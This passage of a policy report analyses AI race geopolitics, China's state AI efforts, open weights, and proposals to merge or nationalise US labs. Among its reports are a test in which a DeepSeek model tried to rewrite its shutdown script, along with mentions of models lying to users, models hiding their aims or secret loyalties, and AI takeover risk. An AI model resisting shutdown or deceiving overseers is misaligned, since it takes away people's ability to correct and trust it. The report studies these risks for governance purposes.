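*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development (2025)* predicts that a race between superpowers will end in one of three ways if superintelligence is feasible:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
- A superpower that is losing attacks the leader's project, which starts a major war.
- People lose control of powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

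The prediction assumes that states fail to set up any international arrangement that can prevent dangerous AI development, and that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. A country's power then depends only on how good its best AI is at that research. The country with the best AI improves fastest, so its lead grows until it can turn that lead into overwhelming military force. For example, if two countries started level and one's AI doubled in capability every six months while the other's doubled every nine, the first country's AI would be four times as capable as the second's after three years.

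The three outcomes don't follow if the rival can keep copying or stealing the leader's models, because the lead may then not grow. They also don't follow if progress stalls before AI can automate research, though the paper warns that weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence. The assumption that states cannot cooperate may also be wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race (2026)* finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. Successful deterrence would be a fourth outcome, in which no state finishes building superintelligence because each expects an attack.

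In the three-outcome model, the losing side attacks when it can see that it is about to lose, so a visible project is more likely to cause a war. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want projects to be more visible. Both could be right, because inspections reassure a rival if the project is holding back but show it when to attack if the project is racing ahead. Openness therefore makes a project safer only if the government running it is willing to slow down or stop.

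### How a race could lead to nuclear war

A strike that destroyed a few data centres would not be a global catastrophe, but a nuclear war between the United States and China could be, especially if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world.

Such a war could begin with a deliberate attack on an AI project. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), countries would be most tempted to attack if AI brought a sudden and decisive advantage, because the country behind would then have to strike soon or accept permanent inferiority. Rendall and colleagues, despite their doubts about such an attack, recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that growing confidence about who will win could be dangerous, because the side that thinks it has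 lost might turn to extreme measures.

The fighting might instead start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that if the United States and China were already fighting there, Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less far-fetched.

A race could also cause a war by accident. Rapid military automation leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that fears losing its deterrent might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. The AI could misread the other side or fall for its deception. One scholar whom Rendall and colleagues cite thinks that an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban crisis that officials avoided.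 Because cyberattacks can be secret, a government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

MAIM could make that last problem worse by giving states another reason to break into each other's computers. If an AI project shares data centres with the armed forces, the victim might mistake an intrusion aimed at the project for preparation for war.

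Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the phrase better describes the pursuit of total dominance. Their defence is convincing if states would sabotage one another even without MAIM, since clear warnings and mild first steps would then be an improvement. It is less convincing if states would otherwise refrain. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments now regard training AI as legitimate and bombing data centres as unacceptable, a norm that MAIM requires to change. If it changed before states had agreed on what would justify sabotage, attacks would become more acceptable but no easier to predict.

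### Whether the threat makes a project safer

Delaney divides the prediction behind MAIM into three claims. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70% likely). It would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as its supporters hope. They also imply a 17% chance that sabotage delays the project but the United States refuses to back down.

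The table adds invented risks of a global catastrophe to these chances.

| What happens | Chance, from Delaney's estimates | Invented risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage causes a delay and the US backs down | 25% | 5% |
| Sabotage causes a delay but the US refuses to back down | 17% | 50% |
| China does not delay the project by six months | 58% | 20% |

The overall risk is about 21%, slightly more than the 20% for a race that nobody disrupts. If an American refusal carried a 30% risk instead of 50%, the overall risk would fall to about 18%, and the threat would be worth having. The result also depends on how dangerous an undisrupted race is. If it carried a 50% risk, the threat would reduce the total to 47% even if every American refusal ended in catastrophe. This helps explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, called in 2023 for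 an international ban whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

These figures leave out the best case for deterrence, in which the United States expects sabotage and never starts the project. That is most likely if sabotage would work without much violence, American leaders know this, and they can check that China isn't secretly building its own superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that states could get better at monitoring and sabotaging each other's projects. If the United States goes ahead anyway, the threat makes the project more dangerous, because it gives China a reason to strike early and the project's leaders a reason to hide and fortify it. This would probably happen with the secret, heavily guarded project that Aschenbrenner proposes. A government project that accepted inspections and could credibly stop would be safer.

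Some researchers at RAND would prefer to make coming second less disastrous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, including that of the AI industry. The effect on the risk of attack depends on what is made resilient. An attack would be less likely if China trusted its nuclear forces to survive, but stronger protection for American data centres could persuade Chinese leaders that they had to attack before the defences were complete.

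## China's state-led AI programme

The case for an American race assumes that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and deterrence by sabotage assumes that China takes superintelligence seriously enough to act against it. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a central Chinese project to build superintelligence. The state spends heavily on AI, but mainly on infrastructure and on getting the rest of the economy to use AI. Private companies build the leading Chinese models, and several of them say they want AGI.

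### What the state plans and pays for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's current priority is "AI Plus", a policy from August 2025 for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its main targets are for adoption. For example, the government wants the adoption rate of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

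Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that China's leaders now care far more about AI than about any other technology. But they value it mostly for what it does for other industries, while Americans tend to treat every advance as a sign of how close AGI is. *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay from October 2025 by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, defends the focus on applications as a deliberate choice of practical returns over speculative breakthroughs.

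The Chinese state funds the chips and computing centres that AI development depends on. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A programme launched in 2022 steers data centres towards western regions with plentiful energy. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

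The state has been fairly relaxed about what the companies release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) reports that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and that two of the strongest Chinese models of the summer came out without any obvious close scrutiny. The government tightened its control in October, when the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading labs, had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

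The state funds and directs the computing centres and AI Plus, so they fit this report's definition of a national AI project better than the frontier models do. A policy that puts the use of AI first takes some pressure off the race, but it could increase the danger of an entrenched government. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that officials want AI use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. A government with that much insight into daily life would be harder to remove, whether or not it ever built superintelligence.

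### Whether a secret project could exist

Some state-funded work openly aims at AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly through robotics, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. She suspects each country imagines the version that suits its own strengths, since China has factories but too few chips, and the United States has chips but too few factories.

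The lack of evidence for a secret project is only moderately reassuring. China hid its early nuclear and missile work, and in the 1960s it built whole industrial cities in remote regions to conceal them from foreigners. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing power China has for AI, because satellites can't show which chips a data centre contains or how heavily they are used. The researchers would be harder to hide, because China has few top AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad.

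Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chance that the state would keep for itself the first Chinese model to match Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Their estimates were 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Keeping one model would be a much smaller step than a crash programme to overtake the American labs. The state could run a secret copy of a company's model on a modest number of chips, but a crash programme would need a large share of the country's best chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

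### Is China racing?

The evidence for a race comes mostly from the companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Earlier that year Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed himself to building AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

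These statements are weaker evidence about the government's views. The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's speech and DeepSeek's success as signs that the party-state now considers AGI both attainable and necessary, but Wu is a chief executive and doesn't speak for the Communist Party. Liang was addressing investors, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. Wanting AGI is also different from racing to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is clearly an exception.

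China's controls on people and technology are better evidence of the state's aims. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. A government in an AI race might do this, but so might one that only wanted to protect trade secrets. The draft export controls of October 2026 are more informative because they would leave open-source releases largely unrestricted. They do not cover technology that is already public, and a ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get nearly automatic licences (Xinhua, 2026). A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine the future of nations would probably not let its companies give away their best models.

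Policy specialists mostly doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are developing everything from chips to applications, but that AGI is not their goal. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. But in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford to lose*, Zhou (2026) reports one academic's view that falling behind could weaken China's position on Taiwan. Chinese policy could change if that view spread among officials.

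China also has much less computing power than the United States. This limits how well it could race but is little evidence of whether it wants to. If the government meant to race despite the shortage, however, it would probably concentrate its chips in one or two labs, and they remain spread among many companies.

Official statements about risk became more serious during 2026. On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. In September, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to cause social disorder. But in November *Qiushi* (2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI might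 develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Leaders who come to believe in the danger of an intelligence explosion might seek an agreement, or they might decide they have to develop the technology first. The day after meeting Xi on 19 November, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

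The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are seriously pursuing AGI and that the state is helping them but not directing a race to superintelligence. This could change before outsiders notice.

### How far Chinese models trail the frontier

One way to measure the gap between Chinese and American models is to count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model it matches on some test. Another is to rank all models at a given moment. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li gives several results from such rankings in *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026). The first row below comes from the June 2026 essay *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*.

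| Chinese model, 2026 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, June | DeepSWE (programming) | Between Anthropic models from February and April |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis (overall ranking of 189 models) | Fourth, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Kimi K3, July | Frontend Code Arena (web programming) | First |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Close to the best closed models |
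| GLM-5.3, by September | CyberGym (finding flaws in visible code) | First, ahead of Mythos 5 |

These tests give different estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. On DeepSWE, GLM 5.2 was about two to four months behind. Less than two months after Anthropic announced Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 overtook it in the overall ranking, though three models still ranked higher. *EU's AI Sovereignty* puts GLM 5.2 five or six months behind the strongest American models released by then, partly because it needed more guidance and checking in daily use.

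Test scores can understate the gap between Chinese and American models. Developers sometimes train a model to do well on well-known tests, so its scores overstate its ability. Rankings also compare released models, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on its chips. American labs have released several stronger models since the summer. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind, and there is no agreed way to measure the gap more exactly.

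A lead of a few months might matter little for translating documents but a great deal for computer security, because defenders who get a powerful model six months before attackers can find and repair many flaws first. A small gap also leaves the leader less room to slow down for safety, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems built six months apart could be very different.

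### Safety rules and open weights

Chinese AI law has mostly dealt with what models tell the public. In July, ChinaTalk observed that the government did not appear to check new models for their ability to help with cyber or biological attacks. The rules are getting broader. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the internet regulator published a new safety framework in September that covers AI agents and open-source models. But the penalties Mills mentions were for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which has little to do with catastrophe.

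The courts may have more influence on how companies build agents. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which companies are liable for harm from generative AI software only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives developers a reason to test agents thoroughly. The incentive is much weaker for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case.

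Open weights are the largest difference between Chinese and American practice. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all let anyone download their leading models. This could raise the risk of catastrophe, because a terrorist group can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Cheap, downloadable models also put commercial pressure on the American labs, which may hurry to stay ahead. But outside researchers can examine open models for dangerous flaws, and no single company or government controls who uses them. A country that gives away its best model will also find it harder to gain a decisive military advantage from it.

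*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test that the safety organisation Concordia AI published in late November 2026. With the provider's filters on, a DeepSeek model tried in 12% of cases to rewrite the script that was meant to shut it down. With the filters off, it tried in 40% of cases. The higher figure is the relevant one for open release, because people who download the weights can run the model without the filters. The behaviour occurred in a test and is far from an actual loss of control, but similar behaviour would matter in a more capable system.

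On 3 December DeepSeek published conditions for releasing future models. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies to each risk separately:

- It can release a model that is less capable than the strongest open model.
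- A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- In the highest tier, the company must document a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines" before it publishes the weights.

DeepSeek also has to test models without the filters of its online service, which addresses the problem that Concordia AI found. The policy should lower the risk if the company follows it, but the first two tiers depend on what other developers have already released. Each new open model therefore raises the level below which the next one needs no special approval, and a series of cautious releases could add up to a dangerous increase in capability. Only the red lines don't depend on other developers' releases, and DeepSeek wrote the policy and can change it.

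The proposed export controls would do little to keep general-purpose open models from spreading, because licences would be nearly automatic. But the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, where the provider can at least watch for misuse. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi's July speech endorsed both openness and control, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them. A ban on open weights would make misuse less likely, but it would also make Chinese AI more secretive, and foreign governments might see the ban as the start of a race.

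### What this means for arguments that assume a Chinese race

Thompson often hears the argument that America should slow down before it loses control of AI, but can't unless China does, and China won't. The evidence weakens the claim that China won't slow down. If the Chinese government isn't directing a race, it has less to give up in an agreement, and its theory journal has now described the danger in terms that American safety researchers would recognise.

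But Chinese companies might reach superintelligence without any state race, so Aschenbrenner could be right that a rival will get there if the United States does not, even though China has no Manhattan Project. How soon they would get there depends partly on American companies' progress. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's experts, says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, which stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier and learn from the companies ahead.

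Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and the American labs stop for a year. If the Chinese labs kept up their pace, they would draw level after six months and finish the year six months ahead. If they moved at half speed once they had nobody to follow, they would finish three months ahead. A six-month pause would end the American lead in both cases but would not put the American labs behind. The evidence therefore supports a short American slowdown better than a long one without an agreement.

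An American crash programme could create the race that its supporters fear, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could help create it. Companies that stood to profit have encouraged that talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and then won lucrative contracts. Alexandr Wang, who spoke for Scale AI and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Chinese officials can read such testimony, and if the United States then started a secret project to gain a decisive advantage, they would have good reason to take the talk seriously, much as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

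Beijing could react quickly because it already has computing centres, a register of AI exports and great power over its companies. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk imagines regulators absorbing part of an existing lab instead of building one from scratch. Merging labs could also speed up the work without new chips. If five labs had equal shares of the country's computing power, a merged lab could train a model with five times as much as any one of them. But the state might run it badly. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, thinks Xi has learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for such breakthroughs.

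An American project would also affect Chinese safety work. Chorzempa says that Chinese labs expect to build on what American labs learn about controlling and securing AI. If the project made this research secret, Chinese developers would lose much of that help just when they had more reason to hurry.

Events in 2026 give a small hint of how China responds to American advances. In early July, after alarm over Mythos had led Washington to tighten control of frontier models, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. The export controls followed in October. The ministry said that they were not aimed at any country, and the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. If China was reacting, it tightened control rather than starting a crash programme. But a powerful commercial model is much less provocative than an announced attempt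 to make China's nuclear deterrent useless.

An American project could increase the risk of a global catastrophe by making a Chinese crash programme more likely, but how much depends on what China would otherwise do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% without a Chinese crash programme and 25% with one. If an American project raised the chance of a Chinese programme from 20% to 60%, it would add 6 percentage points to the risk, and would have to reduce other dangers by more than that to be worthwhile. If China were already 50% likely to start one, a rise to 60% would add only 1.5 points.

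American intelligence agencies could look for signs that China had begun to race, such as leading labs no longer publishing model weights, well-known researchers dropping out of public view, or chips being moved from commercial use to a few guarded sites. A government that waited for such signs would risk losing some of its lead, but acting without them might start a race against a programme much smaller than it feared, as happened when the Allies raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany.

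## Merging the leading labs into one project, national or international

An American project might provoke a Chinese one, but it would also change how American developers compete, how well they protect their models and who controls those models. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought weigh these effects in their analysis of whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They define a merger as any arrangement in which only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The government could bring this about by combining the labs or by shutting down all but the leader. They treat "Western" as more or less American, because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

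### Racing at home and with China

Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to do less to reduce racing among Western labs than it first appears. Teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could slow separate labs through regulation. The benefit of a merger is therefore only the reduction in racing beyond what regulation would have achieved.

Merging the labs would also end whatever competition there is among them to be the safest. In the online discussion of the Forethought analysis, one critic said the previous year had shown no such competition, because companies had felt pressure to publish safety policies but not to make them strong. The critic expected safety to matter to customers about as much as environmental and social labels, which affect purchases only slightly. Davidson answered that customers gain nothing personally from such labels but do gain from an AI that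 serves them faithfully.

In 2025 both became somewhat more pessimistic, after several companies released models that lied to users and people used them anyway. Companies also lose customers only over faults that customers notice. A model that concealed its aims would behave well in everyday use, so competition probably gives companies the least incentive to fix the most dangerous faults. But Davidson doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

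Pooling the labs' chips could lengthen the American lead over China. Besides the Chinese reaction and the political difficulty of pausing, Forethought lists several things that could cancel this gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might merge its own labs more efficiently, or try to hold the American project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the American government underestimated its lead, it would hurry anyway. Davidson and Hadshar can't tell whether a merger would make the race with China more or less intense.

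### Protecting one project or several

A commenter on the Forethought analysis used made-up numbers to show why it matters that a merger leaves thieves fewer targets. If thieves have a 50% chance of success against a merged project and a 33% chance against each of three separate labs, their chance of succeeding against at least one lab is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The three labs would be as safe as the merged project only if thieves' chance against each were about 21% or lower.

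The reply was that the government could protect several labs as well as one. It could probably defend two to five projects at the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and maybe at the fifth. Those two levels are designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Merging could also give more people the chance to leak secrets, since three labs with 100 employees each could turn into a crash programme with 1,000.

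Another commenter objected that the motive to steal a model of a given ability should be the same whoever built it, and that the merged project's defences should be better. Davidson and Hadshar think the merger itself would strengthen the motive, because Washington putting everything into one project would give Chinese leaders more reason to believe that AGI matters above all else and that the United States means to dominate. The effect might be weaker if the government merged the labs to make AI safe, but Davidson and Hadshar think a merger to beat China is much more likely.

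### Who would hold the power

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. The single project would have more chips, money and staff than any separate lab. Competition forces labs to sell their best models soon and at a reasonable price, but a monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price, leaving everyone else less able to shape their own lives. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five, so the project and the government would each become a weaker check on the other.

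Merging the labs would make a coup easier. The plotters would need to control only one project, and no other Western lab would have comparable AI to resist them with. They could also more easily hide a model's loyalty to them. Davidson and Hadshar fear that, even without a coup, a future shaped by a few people would leave less room for groups with different values to experiment and learn from each other.

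Competition does not always protect against these dangers. The head of a lab in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. And if keeping American labs separate would put the United States far enough ahead to dominate China, a slower merged project might spread power more evenly between the two countries. Forethought gives this last possibility little weight because it depends on several assumptions.

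A commenter on the Forethought analysis objected that who controls the project matters only if people stay in control of the AI. The commenter argued that if an AI takeover is likely, the number of projects matters much less than how careful the first successful one is.

### Forethought's tentative answer

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They have not seen a design for a single project with strong enough checks, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had enormous power.

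Davidson and Hadshar also list ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several. Regulation might fail, as it often does in a young field, or China might lack the chips to respond. The risk of an AI takeover might also be large enough to outweigh the risk of dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 3. If it starts at 40%, the merger removes 8 points and adds 3. The effects balance at a takeover risk of 15%, and Davidson and Hadshar put that risk below 10%.

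They think good design matters more than whether there is one project or several. Either approach needs a competent government to work well, whether to manage a single project or to regulate many. This weakens a common argument for merging, that the government can't be trusted to regulate the companies, because a government that regulates carelessly would probably run its own project carelessly too.

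Davidson and Hadshar give other reasons to doubt that a merger is inevitable, besides the fact that governments can get involved without one. Rising training costs may leave room for only a few projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. One lab might still use AI to speed up its own research until nobody could challenge it. To prevent this, the government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

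These answers show that a merger is avoidable, but the remedy for one lab pulling far ahead may come too late. The government would have to restrain the country's most successful AI company just when officials most wanted to stay ahead of China.

### Is every project another gamble?

The most forceful reply in the Forethought discussion compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are unsafe. Each project draws at least once, so more projects mean more chances of an unsafe AI, even if none of them hurries. The commenter does not expect a safe AI to make up for an unsafe one, because attacking people is easier than protecting them. The commenter cites engineered pandemics and the 8% of American presidents who were assassinated in office. A single project could draw slowly, examine each AI and use the safe ones for safety research before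 drawing again.

Davidson replied that a single responsible lab could reduce the risk for everyone, just as a single reckless one could raise it. A responsible lab might find and share a way to control advanced AI, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or show that a company can develop AI carefully and still make money. The critic thought these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give away valuable secrets. DeepSeek published its release conditions days after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to avoid being shut down. That fits Davidson's view that evidence can change what labs do, though the timing doesn't show that the report was the reason.

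Davidson would prefer five projects, two of which had solved the problem of controlling AI, to a single project with a 40% chance of solving it. If an unsafe AI would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, the single project would carry a 60% risk. The five projects would be safer if the two safe AIs had more than a 40% chance of containing the three unsafe ones. Davidson thinks having at least one safe project currently matters more than avoiding unsafe ones, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

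Davidson had become more worried about racing by 2025, when he wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. With two, each project would still have a rival that could expose a secret loyalty, but most of the extra gambles would be removed. The government would also have fewer labs to secure.

### Slower progress and a partial merger

John Wentworth, another participant in the Forethought discussion, argued that a merger would massively slow progress, and that this was the most important consideration. He granted that the Manhattan Project was fast, but said that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it. He thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, because many small projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one large reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money.

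Others doubted that concentrated funding had slowed fusion, since the cause may have been inadequate magnets and electronics. But many of today's fusion companies use alternative designs from the 1960s, which suggests that concentrating the funding left promising ideas unexplored. AI in 2026 also resembles fusion in the 1960s more than the atomic bomb project in 1942, because several well-funded groups are already working on it.

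Wentworth counts slower progress, a common objection to a merger, as an argument for it because it gives safety researchers more time. Davidson and Hadshar thought this was reasonable but did not want a slowdown that also made the project less competent at safety. The delay would help less if Chinese labs used it to catch up. A single project would at least be easier to stop deliberately, because fewer people would have to agree.

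Another proposal is to merge only the first stage of AI development. One project would pre-train a model and test it for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would then adapt the model to particular uses and compete to sell it. The project could not sell AI services, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices, and no Western company could gain by rushing the next big training run.

This design would guard well against high prices and limited access, but less well against a coup. The project would have each new model first and would train AI agents to do its own research, so a group inside it could secretly use these systems before any company received a copy. The plan would therefore need outside inspectors in the project as well as market competition, and its supporters concede that nobody yet knows whether such limits would work.

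### Safety features for a government project

One commenter thought researchers could do more good by preparing advice for a president who had already decided to merge the labs. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gives such advice in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* without taking a position on whether a merger would be wise. The table matches her seven safety features to the routes by which a project can change the risk.

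| Feature | How it would work | Main route addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Too little safety work |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Too little safety work, racing |
| Board | Independent experts can refuse permission to train or use a model | Too little safety work, racing |
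| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for flaws in the safety methods, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Too little safety work |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks foreign projects and prepares for emergencies | Racing, war, theft, coups |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty | Racing, war |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much work AI systems may take over | Too little safety work |

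An employee who wanted to stop a training run would contact a senior colleague on duty, who would halt it. That colleague would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not persuade them to let the run continue. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from higher up. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines stop the line. The president could also order a halt through the same colleague.

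The board would decide whether work could continue at four points: before pre-training, after it, before the project used the model internally, and before the model gained more access to computers or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step was safe. For comparison, American regulators expect a nuclear reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following her rules would delay AGI.

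A government trying to beat China would be tempted to drop such rules. She wants Congress to give the board binding powers, which the Manhattan Project's advisory committee lacked in 1945. The intelligence office would be separate from the teams building AI, because those teams could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster. The limit on automated research is based on how much people can check. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

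None of the seven features is mainly about preventing theft, though she expects the project to spend heavily on security. The larger gap is power concentration, which she says deserves serious attention but leaves outside the scope of her proposal. She does ask the government to prepare for a coup by people inside the project, perhaps by planning an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those measures might stop a rogue manager, but they would be little use against a president who commands the military. The board could not stop a president either, because her proposal limits it to judging whether a model is technically safe, and an AI that faithfully helped a president crush the opposition might pass that test.

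### The nationalisation debate of 2026

By 2026 the idea of public ownership had spread well beyond AI researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes the idea, also mentions reports that Trump officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring equity or sharing profits.

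If a government bought shares in the labs, they would remain separate companies. A government that owned half of every lab might have less reason to let them race, since it would share in the profits whichever lab won. But it would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate, which could make it more reluctant to stop a dangerous product.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies completely. He argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a few untrustworthy oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He adds in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get no compensation.

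Ackerman thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets it direct private industry for national defence. *Safety Features* describes how the government might do this, by compelling companies to accept its contracts and by taking control of so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts.

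Ackerman gives good reasons to distrust the companies, but they don't show that the government would be safer. He worries that AI firms are becoming part of the security state, and nationalisation would complete that process. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic drop its limits on how people can use its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). A law that lets the government seize a dangerous technology can also let it remove the safeguards. Seizure without payment might also drive away researchers the project would need.

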